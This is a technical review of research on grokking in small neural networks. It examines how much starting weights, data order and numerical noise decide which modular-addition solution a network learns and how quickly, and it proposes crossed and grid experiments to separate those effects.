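A simplified neuron shows how the mask and the starting weights of a grokked ticket could each contribute. Suppose the neuron connects directly to the p inputs, as in He and colleagues' network, and its trained weights follow a wave at frequency k. Magnitude pruning ignores signs, so it keeps inputs near both the peaks and the troughs. If it keeps 40% of the inputs, it keeps those within 36 degrees of a peak or trough. The mask repeats twice per cycle of the wave, so its frequency is 2k.

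The mask shows which inputs are important but not whether each one's weight should be positive or negative. If most of the initial weights already had the right signs, rewinding would restore those signs, while new random weights would have the right sign only half the time.

With new weights, the mask would still slightly favour frequency k. Averaged over random draws, a wave at that frequency with its peaks and troughs in the right places would have about 1.8 times the squared strength of a typical wave under the same mask. A grokked mask could therefore favour its old frequency even with new weights, though the effect could be much stronger with the original weights. The size of the effect could differ in Minegishi and colleagues' network because the pattern there is split between the embedding and the next layer.

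### Crossing masks and starting weights

The most direct test would cross the masks and starting weights of two runs. Runs A and B would use the same training pairs and the same data order but different initial weights. After both generalized, the experimenter would prune each one and train four tickets:

$$m_A\odot\theta_A,\quad m_A\odot\theta_B,\quad m_B\odot\theta_A,\quad m_B\odot\theta_B$$

The first and last are ordinary grokked tickets, and the other two are crossed. Let $T_{AB}$ be the generalization time with A's mask and B's weights, and define the other times in the same way. The average slowdown from crossing is

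$$M=\sqrt{\frac{T_{AB}\,T_{BA}}{T_{AA}\,T_{BB}}}$$

If M is 1, a mask works as well with the other run's weights as with its own. In Minegishi and colleagues' main comparison, ordinary tickets are 38 times faster than the full network. With that speedup, an M of about 38 would mean that crossing removes the whole benefit.

The experimenter should also record each neuron's final frequency and memorization time, since a ticket could keep its speed but learn a different solution. The explanations make different predictions:

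| What makes the ticket fast | Crossed tickets | Crossed tickets after matching neurons | Ticket with its mask shuffled within layers | Final frequencies in crossed tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mask contains the solution | Fast | Fast | Slow | Follow the mask |
| The mask fits one set of starting weights | Slow | Slow | Slow | No firm prediction |
| The mask fits, apart from the order of the neurons | Slow | Faster | Slow | Follow the mask after matching |
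| The number of weights kept in each layer | Fast | Fast | Fast | Do not follow the mask |
| The weight norm during training | Fast if the norms match | Fast if the norms match | Fast if the norms match | No firm prediction |

If each neuron's starting weights determine its frequency, the final frequencies should follow the starting weights that remain after masking, so changing either the mask or the weights could change them. If data order or numerical noise decides the outcome, repeated runs of the same ticket should differ from each other about as much as crossed tickets differ from ordinary ones.

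Both sets of starting weights come from networks that grokked, so the experiment should also include new weights that played no part in choosing a mask. Two runs are also too few. Testing many pairs of runs, including fast and slow seeds, would show whether some starting weights do well under every mask. Such weights would be better evidence for a lucky initialization than a ticket that works only with its own mask.

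Matching neurons between runs is harder on modular addition than on images, because reordering the neurons cannot match runs that use different frequencies. Renaming the input numbers could make the frequencies match, but it would also change which pairs are in the training set. The cleanest comparison would use runs that happened to learn the same frequencies.

A literature search found no published version of this crossed experiment on modular addition. The closest test of the starting weights comes from Edelman and colleagues' parity networks, where most five-neuron networks with redrawn starting weights failed to improve as the originals did. GrokTransfer comes closest to testing the mask, because its copied embedding worked in a larger network whose other weights were new, but it supplied trained values instead of a mask.

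## Can the starting weights predict which solution is learned?

Researchers can test a lottery account without a pruning mask by measuring the weights before training and checking whether they predict the solution the network learns. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* on addition modulo 59, where a network can use 29 frequencies.

Ding and colleagues' network represents each number by an embedding of 128 adjustable values. It joins the embeddings of a and b end to end and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, with enough weight decay to make the networks generalize quickly. Their results are therefore about which solution a network learns, not how long it takes.

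### The strength of a frequency at initialization

If $E_n$ is the embedding of the number n, the Fourier coefficient of frequency k is

$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi i kn/p}\,E_n$$

The signal of frequency k is $\lVert F_k\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared sizes of the 128 entries in $F_k$. It measures how strongly the embedding varies at that frequency. After training, only three to five frequencies had a large signal, and the signals of the rest had decayed almost to zero. Ding and colleagues say that the frequencies with large signals survived.

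In one experiment, researchers drew ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new hidden-layer weights and a new data split every time. A frequency's survival rate is the share of those 50 runs in which it survived. Frequencies with a higher starting signal tended to have a higher survival rate, with a correlation of 0.85.

In a random embedding of this size, the signals initially vary by only about 9% around their average, and the strongest of the 29 is usually less than 20% above the average. A small lead therefore seems to improve a frequency's chances considerably. The frequencies within a single neuron start much further apart, because their differences do not average out over 128 dimensions.

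A correlation with survival rates is less informative about any one run. If a frequency survives in half of its 50 runs, the embedding alone did not determine whether it survived. Ding and colleagues note that frequencies with a large starting signal sometimes die out. The hidden-layer weights, the data split or noise during training must also affect the outcome, but the experiment cannot separate their effects because the first two changed together. The hidden-layer weights are also part of the initialization, so a measurement that included them might predict more.

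Ding and colleagues also measured how each signal changed over the first four training steps. Weight decay made every signal fall, but frequencies whose signals fell more slowly survived more often. A linear classifier that used the signal and its rate of change at step 4 separated surviving from dead frequencies with 83.8% accuracy.

The 83.8% accuracy is hard to interpret because Ding and colleagues do not report how many surviving and dead frequencies were in the classifier's data. It would be a good result if the data contained equal numbers of each. In the natural mix, it would be little or no better than always predicting that a frequency dies, which is right 90% of the time if three of 29 frequencies survive and 83% of the time if five do. The classifier also uses information from the first few steps of training.

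A clearer test would be to pick the four frequencies with the strongest starting signals and count how many survive. If four frequencies survive, four random picks would include an average of 0.55 survivors.

### Raising, lowering and removing frequencies

Ding and colleagues also changed the starting signals directly. They split an embedding into its frequencies, scaled one of them up or down, put the embedding back together and trained as usual. A frequency with a signal far stronger than the others survived in nearly every run, and one with a signal far below average rarely did. So the starting signal affects which frequencies survive, at least when the differences are large.

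In another experiment, the experimenters changed only the starting weights, giving two randomly selected frequencies a substantial signal and reducing the other 27 to almost nothing. The stronger of the two always survived training, and the weaker one survived more often the larger its initial signal was. But in some runs, frequencies that had started near zero grew back and became part of the final solution.

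They then tested whether the frequencies that end up strongest in an ordinary run are better than others. After training a network normally, they went back to its starting embedding, removed everything except the frequency that had ended up strongest, and trained it again. The network regrew other frequencies and finished with four. When they kept the two strongest, the network solved the task with just those two and reached a low loss sooner than the original had. When they kept one or two random frequencies instead, training went badly and the network finished with at least three.

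Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting embedding significantly influences which frequencies the network learns. But they identified the best pair from a completed run, so the pair contains information from training. They compare it to a pruning mask, which also contains such information.

The pair may also have worked because its two frequencies complement each other. On the full table with a prime modulus, all frequencies are equally useful on their own, but some pairs work better than others. If each frequency adds its cosine score with equal weight, then at p = 59, frequencies 1 and 2 together give the right answer a lead of only 0.03 over the highest-scoring wrong answer, while frequencies 1 and 9 give it a lead of 0.34. A frequency's chance of being learned may therefore depend on which others are growing, which its own starting signal does not capture.

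### How many frequencies survive

The number of surviving frequencies rose as Ding and colleagues increased the embedding size from 16 to 128. It also rose with the modulus and fell with stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize.

To test how useful a random embedding is without training, researchers froze it and trained only the hidden layers and output. Test loss was much lower with more than 59 embedding dimensions than with slightly fewer. With at least 59 dimensions, a random embedding already contains perfect circles that the hidden layers can use.

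This cannot explain why only some frequencies survive, because all 29 circles are available at 128 dimensions. Ding and colleagues also measured how closely each frequency's part of the starting embedding resembled a circle. The results were inconclusive about whether a closer resemblance made a frequency more likely to survive.

They went on to model how the frequencies influence one another. If x is the list of all 29 signals, their model is

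$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Ax+b$$

Each entry of the table A gives the effect of one frequency's signal on the growth of another, positive if it helps and negative if it hinders. The model closely matched the first 1,000 steps of training, even when most entries of A were zero. After that, the gradient on the embedding was so small that weight decay caused nearly all the change in it. A more complicated model based on predator-prey equations also fitted well, but its errors grew quickly when Ding and colleagues used it to calculate a run from its starting point.

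Ding and colleagues estimated the linear model's 870 coefficients from runs they had already completed. The model describes how those runs developed. It could predict a new run only if the coefficients carried over between runs or followed from the starting weights.

### Predicting a neuron and predicting a network

Starting weights could determine each neuron's frequency even when networks trained from different seeds all learn the same set of frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the network trained on addition modulo 23 used all 11 frequencies. With another seed, neuron 7 might have frequency 3 instead of frequency 9, but the network would still use all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern on a generalized form of modular addition, with one frequency per neuron and nearly equal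 numbers of neurons at each frequency.

Larger moduli make little difference to this argument. If 512 neurons each settled on one of the 56 frequencies at p = 113, independently and with equal odds, the chance that at least one frequency would go unused is about 0.6%.

A network's architecture determines whether there is a small set of frequencies to predict. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares networks on moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every frequency. Adding a trainable embedding or more hidden layers cut the number to a handful, and the researchers do not know why. A shared embedding may be part of the reason, since no neuron can use a frequency that has disappeared from the embedding, but extra layers had the same effect, so it can't be the whole reason.

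Ding and colleagues' starting signal describes the embedding that all the neurons share, so it is better suited than any one neuron's frequency to explaining differences between seeds.

The task can also favour some frequencies before the starting weights have any influence. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network with squaring neurons learned addition modulo 20 from inputs made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the strongest wave first, then the next. The usual input, an arbitrary symbol for each number, contains every frequency equally, so small differences in the starting weights can have more influence. The order of the training examples can also determine which solution the network learns, as LeDoux showed with sorted batches.

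### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can also use the same frequencies in different ways. The clock method adds the angles of a and b. The pizza method averages their positions, which gives a point inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints for 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 lie on the same line through the centre, and so does the midpoint for 8 + 10, which also makes 6 on a 12-hour clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The score of candidate c is

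$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The clock method lacks the first factor. This factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined got 32.8% of pairs right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. Smaller contributions from other circles handled the remaining pairs.

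Zhong and colleagues changed which method networks learned by varying the attention rate. At a rate of 0, a transformer gives both inputs the same fixed weight, and at 1 it uses ordinary learned attention. Among one-layer transformers with circular embeddings, those with low rates mostly learned the pizza and those with high rates mostly learned the clock. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher rate. The researchers' explanation is that the clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

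These experiments provide less evidence about initialization, because each run in the main comparison had its own randomly drawn attention rate, so the variety in what the runs learned reflects both the settings and the seeds. Only 34% of the successful one-layer runs had circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve.

There is some evidence that the seed affects which solution a network learns at fixed settings. With ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a pizza network "after several tries". They also trained several simpler designs repeatedly at fixed settings. Results varied between runs of the same design, but changing the design could shift the whole distribution of results, for example by joining the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them.

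Early training does not always reveal which algorithm a network will end up with. One network that ended with the clock algorithm showed a pizza-like pattern early on, which then faded. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the main circles in a pizza network begin as lottery tickets, but they did not test this by measuring the starting weights.

It is also disputed whether the clock and the pizza are really different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks. The input to a typical first-layer neuron has the form

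$$\cos(w_k a+\phi_L)+\cos(w_k b+\phi_R)$$

If the two phases are equal in every neuron at a given frequency, the neurons' inputs vary in two dimensions and form a disc, as the pizza method requires. If the phases are independent, the inputs vary in four dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

Transformers with fixed attention, transformers with learned attention, and a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues all produced the disc. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Only networks that joined the two embeddings end to end produced the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. However, they analyzed the first layer, and Zhong and colleagues had found clear differences in the final scores. On either account, the network's design affects which method it learns far more visibly than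 the seed does.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argues that all these networks share one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. An approximate calculation in the paper suggests that, for a modulus of $n$, about $\ln n$ randomly selected frequencies give the right answer a reasonable lead half the time. This is 4.1 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and 4.7 for 113, close to the numbers that Ding and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues observed. At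 this level of description, networks from every seed learn the same algorithm and use roughly the same number of frequencies, so the starting weights can influence only which frequencies they use.

### Different circuits from the same starting weights

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the starting weights and data the same and changed the training rule. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same periodic method, but the number of neurons that carried it out varied by rule.

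To count the neurons in use, they calculated

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

where $a_j$ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. The result is 256 if all the neurons have equal outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training with the Adam optimizer used about 154 neurons in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in that layer received one of the same size, the count rose to 254. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

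The random seed made little difference to how many neurons the network used. Under ordinary training, the network still used nearly all its neurons when it had just fitted its training data, and the number fell during the grokking delay. When Sager and colleagues switched a grokked network to the other training rule, its computation spread over more neurons or became concentrated in fewer, while test accuracy stayed above 95%. Starting weights alone therefore cannot predict the size of a circuit, though they may influence which neurons are in it.

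### Equivalent solutions to the same task

After a network has memorized its training data, weight decay pushes it toward the smallest weights that still fit. There may be many such solutions, and the starting weights could affect which one it reaches. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether all of these solutions generalize. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, as in the table for modular addition.

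A theorem about modular addition covers every set of weights that fits the training pairs by a fixed margin with the smallest possible norm. Even the least accurate of these solutions approaches perfect test accuracy as the modulus grows, provided that the training set remains a fixed share of the table. The theorem does not guarantee that a real training run reaches such a solution. If it does, the starting weights can influence which one it reaches, but they have little effect on whether that solution generalizes.

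Gu and colleagues randomly renamed the rows, columns and answers of the addition table for p = 97 in ten ways and trained three networks on each version. All 30 networks generalized, with final test accuracies between 96.9% and 100%. Their timing varied more, with test accuracy reaching the midpoint of its rise anywhere from step 13,000 to step 21,000. The training seed accounted for an estimated 93% of the variance in this timing.

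Outcomes varied more on tables with 64 symbols, when the networks trained on about 30% of the entries. Gu and colleagues trained six networks on each type of table:

| Table | Runs that began to generalize | Median final accuracy | Runs at 99% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six binary digits, each added modulo 2 | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| Addition modulo 64 | 6 | 94.9% | 3 |
| Two numbers, each added modulo 8 | 6 | 94.1% | 2 |
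| Addition modulo 8 combined with a random table | 4 | 23.1% | 1 |

In the last row, final accuracies ranged from 4% to 99%, but the random part of the table also differed between some runs, so the starting weights were not the only thing that changed.

Some networks learned only part of the answer, and the part could differ from run to run. In one type of table, each answer contained two binary digits and a 16-way random component. A network could learn the first digit, the second digit, or whether the two were equal. These three features are equivalent under renaming, just as single frequencies are for a prime modulus. In one run, the network was right 45.6% of the time, close to chance, on the yes-or-no feature that Gu and colleagues had selected in advance, but 98.6% of the time on another, equivalent feature. They did not check whether the starting weights had favoured that feature,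 and an accidental imbalance in the training pairs could also have favoured it.

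## How much of the difference between seeds comes from initialization?

A new seed usually changes several things at once, so running more seeds measures the total spread in generalization times more precisely but doesn't show what causes it. To isolate the effect of initialization, an experimenter has to vary it separately from everything else.

### Splitting the variance

The best design is a grid. The experimenter chooses several initializations and several data orders, trains a network for every combination, and repeats each combination at least once. Repeats have the same starting weights and see the same examples in the same order, so only numerical noise can make them differ. The generalization time of repeat r with initialization i and data order j is then

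$$y_{ijr}=\mu+a_i+b_j+c_{ij}+e_{ijr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the average effect of the initialization across all orders, and $b_j$ is the average effect of the order across all initializations. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that combination, and $e_{ijr}$ is the remainder. If the four effects are independent, their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{init}}+\sigma^2_{\text{order}}+\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}+\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}$$

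*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses the same kind of split for game-playing agents, with training seeds and game maps as the two factors.

This table illustrates a strong interaction with invented generalization times, in thousands of steps. Each entry is the average of two repeats, one 1,000 steps faster than the average and the other 1,000 steps slower.

| Invented data | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
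|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 5 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| Initialization B | 18 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Initialization C | 13 | 8 | 21 | 14 |
| Average | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

The average times for initialization A and order 1 are each 1 below the overall average of 13, so if their effects simply added, the time for the pair would be 11. The actual time is 5, which makes the interaction −6. Across the table, the variance is 0.67 for initialization, 0.67 for order, 24 for the interaction and 1 for the remainder, so the interaction accounts for 91% of the total. Each initialization is the fastest with one of the three orders, so none is lucky regardless of order.

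An experiment that varies one factor at a time would miss this. With the order fixed at 1, changing the initialization gives times of 5, 18 and 13. Their variance is 28.7, which is larger than the total variance of 26.3 for the whole table. Changing the order with the initialization fixed at A gives the same three times, so either experiment alone would seem to show that its factor explains all the variance.

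The reason is that an experiment with a fixed order measures the initialization variance plus the interaction and the remainder, and an experiment with a fixed initialization also includes those last two parts. On average over the values at which the other factor could be fixed,

$$V_{\text{init only}}+V_{\text{order only}}-V_{\text{both}}=\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}+\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}$$

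This makes it possible to estimate the combined size of the interaction and remainder from experiments that never built a full grid.

*What causes the test error?* (2020) describes a related problem in theoretical work on test error. Some earlier analyses split the variance one factor at a time. Either the training sample or the initialization could seem to dominate, depending on the order of the split, because each could absorb the interaction between them. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) also considers interactions, and compares its own method, which accounts for them, with the common practice of fixing all other random factors at a single value.

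A real grid also needs a correction for sampling. With J orders and R repeats, the average for one initialization still contains 1/J of the interaction variance and 1/(JR) of the remainder. The estimate for initialization is therefore

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{init}}=\text{Var}(\text{row averages})-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{J}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{JR}$$

If the invented table were a sample from a larger set of seeds, this correction would be larger than the variance between the row averages, so the estimated effect of initialization alone would be zero.

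### Same starting weights, different outcomes

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured how much numerical noise can matter by training a published language model with only 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10, written as text. A run counted as grokking if its best test accuracy reached 70%.

Ootani ran two tests comparing runs with the same seed. He first changed the number of processor threads from one to four, which affects only how the computer rounds its sums. In the second test, he moved training from a CPU to a GPU, with a higher weight decay.

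| | One thread or four | CPU or GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 300 | 100 |
| Grokked in the first setup | 74 | 86 |
| Grokked in the second setup | 81 | 85 |
| Seeds whose outcome changed | 49 | 19 |
| Changes expected if seeds had no influence | 115 | 25 |

The last row is calculated from the grokking rates. In both tests, the overall grokking rate barely changed, but the outcomes for many individual seeds did. When the number of threads changed, one seed's test accuracy fell from 80% to zero and another's rose from 25% to 100%. Runs with four and sixteen threads gave identical results for every seed, so the runs had no other source of randomness.

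The thread test flipped the outcome for 16% of seeds, fewer than half as many as it would have if seeds had no influence, so the seed still mattered a great deal. The device test flipped 19%, which Ootani emphasizes is a similar share, but this was closer to the number expected by chance. In that test, 76 of the 86 seeds that grokked on the CPU also grokked on the GPU, but so did 9 of the 14 that had failed on the CPU, so knowing the outcome on one device helped only a little in predicting the outcome on the other.

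Initialization cannot explain any of the differences between seeds in this study, because every run loaded the same pretrained weights and the seed changed only the data split and the batch order. Even so, among ten seeds that all grokked, test accuracy began its sharp rise anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760. Data split, batch order and rounding can therefore produce a more than twofold difference in timing even when the starting weights are identical. This study could not test how much random starting weights would have added.

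The network is very small, and it had already trained on 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from the web, so its starting weights were not random. The task has only 100 possible pairs, and the choice of which ones to hold out could make a large difference. Moving the accuracy threshold between 60% and 80% changed the number of flipped seeds from 45 to 62 in the thread test and from 8 to 23 in the device test. Training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy while the network learned, so the results are mainly about whether the network generalizes and give little evidence about what causes a long delay before it generalizes.

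Ootani also describes how easily a few runs can mislead. In early comparisons, changing the thread count appeared to cut the grokking rate from 95% to 55%, and using a GPU appeared to cut it from 95% to 45%. Both effects disappeared when he ran paired comparisons across many seeds.

### Seed variance in grokking time

Kataria measured how much generalization time varies between seeds by training five randomly initialized networks in each of ten settings from his study of modular addition and division. The median standard deviation was 8% of the average generalization time. He also estimated that initialization accounts for about 1% to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of generalization time.

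The second figure compares the differences between seeds with the variation across settings, so it is not a share of the differences between seeds. The ten settings varied in width, training data, learning rate and weight decay, and their average generalization times ranged from 300 to 13,120 steps, so an 8% difference between seeds looks small by comparison. Gu and colleagues' estimate of 93% for the seed came from runs that all had the same settings, so the two percentages have different denominators and are compatible.

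Kataria's seeds may also have changed more than the initialization. He used full-batch training, which rules out batch order, and describes the repeated runs as having different random initializations. But he does not say whether they had the same data split. If they didn't, the 8% includes the effects of the split as well as numerical noise.

The variation differs across settings. Kataria gives a maximum of 18% in the text, but his table lists a standard deviation of 68% for one setting, where four of the five networks grokked. In another setting, all five networks have a recorded time of exactly 300 steps. Judging by the averages and standard deviations, he probably checked accuracy only every 100 steps, too rarely to measure small differences between networks that generalize this quickly.

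Kataria's median of 8% is also low compared with some transformer experiments, such as Mehendale and Chopra's, where generalization times varied more than threefold under the same settings. Kataria's networks were simpler, and many had more training data, so his median may not apply to the slower runs that researchers usually study.

### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers have separated initialization from data order more often in other kinds of training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text. They trained five models with different initializations, five with different data orders and five with both changed. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only initialization changed, 0.0072 when only data order changed and 0.0082 when both changed.

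By the formula above, initialization accounts for 23% of the variance, data order for 14%, and the interaction and remainder for 63%. If initialization and data order had separate and equally large effects, changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The observed value is smaller, which suggests that the two interact.

These percentages are very rough, because a standard deviation from five models is unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, if the losses follow a normal distribution. Kim and colleagues also used the same data order in every epoch, which may have strengthened the effect of data order, as in LeDoux's experiments.

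The same pattern appears in a much larger set of image classifiers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) uses separate seeds for initialization, data order and random alterations to the images. Across 4,000 runs, changing only the initialization gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when all three seeds changed. Once the initialization varies, the other two factors add only about 2% of the variance. The remaining 98% includes every interaction that involves initialization, so it can't all be attributed to initialization alone.

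One explanation is that training is sensitive to almost any disturbance. In the same paper, networks that received a small disturbance during training made different predictions from undisturbed networks with the same seed, especially if the disturbance came early. If any change to the weights or the data order led to a new random outcome, then changing only the initialization, only the order or both would give the same standard deviation. All the variance would come from the interaction between the two factors, so it could not be usefully attributed to either one.

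*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares small language models that differ only in initialization or only in data order. It finds that data order may have a somewhat larger effect than initialization on how much different kinds of text contribute over the course of training, though this comparison also uses only a few runs.

### Crossed experiments outside grokking

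In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) took BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, and trained it further on short classification tasks. For three of the tasks, they ran all 625 combinations of 25 initializations and 25 data orders. Fixing either factor hardly reduced the spread in accuracy or the equivalent score. The table applies the variance formula to two of these tasks and to the results from Kim and colleagues.

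| Experiment | Initialization | Data order | Interaction and remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, pretraining | 23% | 14% | 63% |
| Dodge and colleagues, recognizing paraphrases | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| Dodge and colleagues, judging grammar | 21% | 12% | 68% |

The percentages for Dodge and colleagues are approximate because they come from rounded averages of standard deviations. Each combination was run only once, so the grid also cannot separate the interaction from numerical noise. Part of the spread comes from failed runs, which did little better than always choosing the most common answer.

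Some initializations did seem better than others. One was best on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. On every task, Dodge and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between the best and worst initializations and between the best and worst data orders. But they picked these extremes after seeing the results, and comparing the best and worst of 25 equally good groups would typically give a p-value a little below 0.01 by chance. Three of their eight p-values were far lower than that, including 0.000002 for the comparison between initializations on recognizing paraphrases.

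In this experiment, only the 2,048 weights of the final layer started at random values, because all the others came from pretraining. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much the random starting weights of a whole network matter.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained networks that generate images and varied three random factors one at a time: the initialization of the whole network, the order of the data, and the noise that this type of network adds to its training images. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Varying initialization alone produced 45% of the total variance in FID, compared with 25% for data order and 59% for noise. These shares add up to 129%, so some of the variance counts more than once.

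Dufour and colleagues then crossed ten initializations with fifteen pairings of data order and training noise. The initialization that did best on average came first in only five pairings, while the one that did worst on average came last in eight. The average correlation between the rankings in any two pairings was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and about 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated. A good initialization therefore gave a modest advantage that data order and training noise could easily reverse.

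Numerical noise mattered far less in Dufour and colleagues' experiments than in Ootani's. When they retrained a network 24 times with every seed fixed, the final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their total size, but the standard deviation in FID was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds changed. This may be because FID varies continuously, while Ootani counted whether each run crossed a threshold, and a small difference can change that result when a run is close to the threshold.

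### Generalization to unfamiliar data

Two crossed experiments are closer to grokking because they measure which general rule a network learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could classify the training examples correctly by checking either whether each string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or whether the parentheses were properly nested. The researchers then tested the networks on new strings such as ")(", which pass only the first check, to find out which rule each had learned.

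Li and colleagues crossed five initializations with three data orders in each of 18 settings. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings, but changing either the initialization or the data order could shift accuracy on new kinds by more than 90 percentage points. The two factors produced similar ranges of accuracy overall.

Those ranges include the interaction between initialization and order, so they do not show that the two have separate effects of equal size. Li and colleagues do not report the interaction, but their grid contains the information needed for a better estimate, and they have released all 270 models. Many of the networks that learned the nesting rule settled on it long after they had mastered the training data, much as in grokking. Li and colleagues report how initialization and order affected final accuracy, but not how they affected this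 delay.

The clearest evidence of an interaction comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park trained 278 transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks differed only in initialization and data order. They then trained each network to calculate the angle between two lines, a new task, using cities from the same part of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed cities from the Americas with cities from elsewhere.

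The networks finished the first stage with losses within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. Yang and Park recombined the initializations and data orders from ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initialization would do with other orders, or how well its order would do with other initializations. Their result resembles the invented table, where a good outcome depends on the particular combination of initialization and order.

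A network in this study can keep a chance advantage after the first stage. When Yang and Park repeated the second stage with fourteen different data orders, the best and worst networks mostly kept their places. But the first stage had already combined the effects of initialization and data order, so these stable differences are not evidence that initialization alone gave the best networks their advantage.

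### What a grid for grokking would need

No published study appears to have tested several initializations with each of several data orders and measured grokking time. LeDoux varied the data order but used only one set of starting weights. Ding and colleagues repeated training from the same initial embeddings, but changed the other starting weights and the data split together.

For full-batch training, the natural design would train a network for each combination of initialization and data split. Experiments with small batches also need to vary the data order separately, because it too can change the outcome. The variance should be calculated on the logarithm of generalization time, so that a few very slow runs do not dominate it. Runs that never generalize have no generalization time, but leaving them out would make the seeds look more alike than they are.

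If the software forces every calculation into a fixed order, two repeats of the same combination will be identical and the remainder will be zero. The experimenter could instead change the number of threads between repeats, as Ootani did, to see how much of the apparent interaction is sensitivity to rounding.

The same grid could show whether initialization determines which frequencies a network learns. At p = 113, two unrelated sets of five would have 0.45 frequencies in common on average. If runs with the same initialization but different data splits shared many more than that, the starting weights would be influencing the result. Comparing runs with the same split but different initializations would measure the influence of the data split in the same way.

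A useful estimate would take many initializations. With only ten, the standard error of the estimated variance between initializations would be nearly half the variance itself, even without any interaction or noise. With a fixed budget, adding initializations would therefore usually help more than repeating each combination many times.
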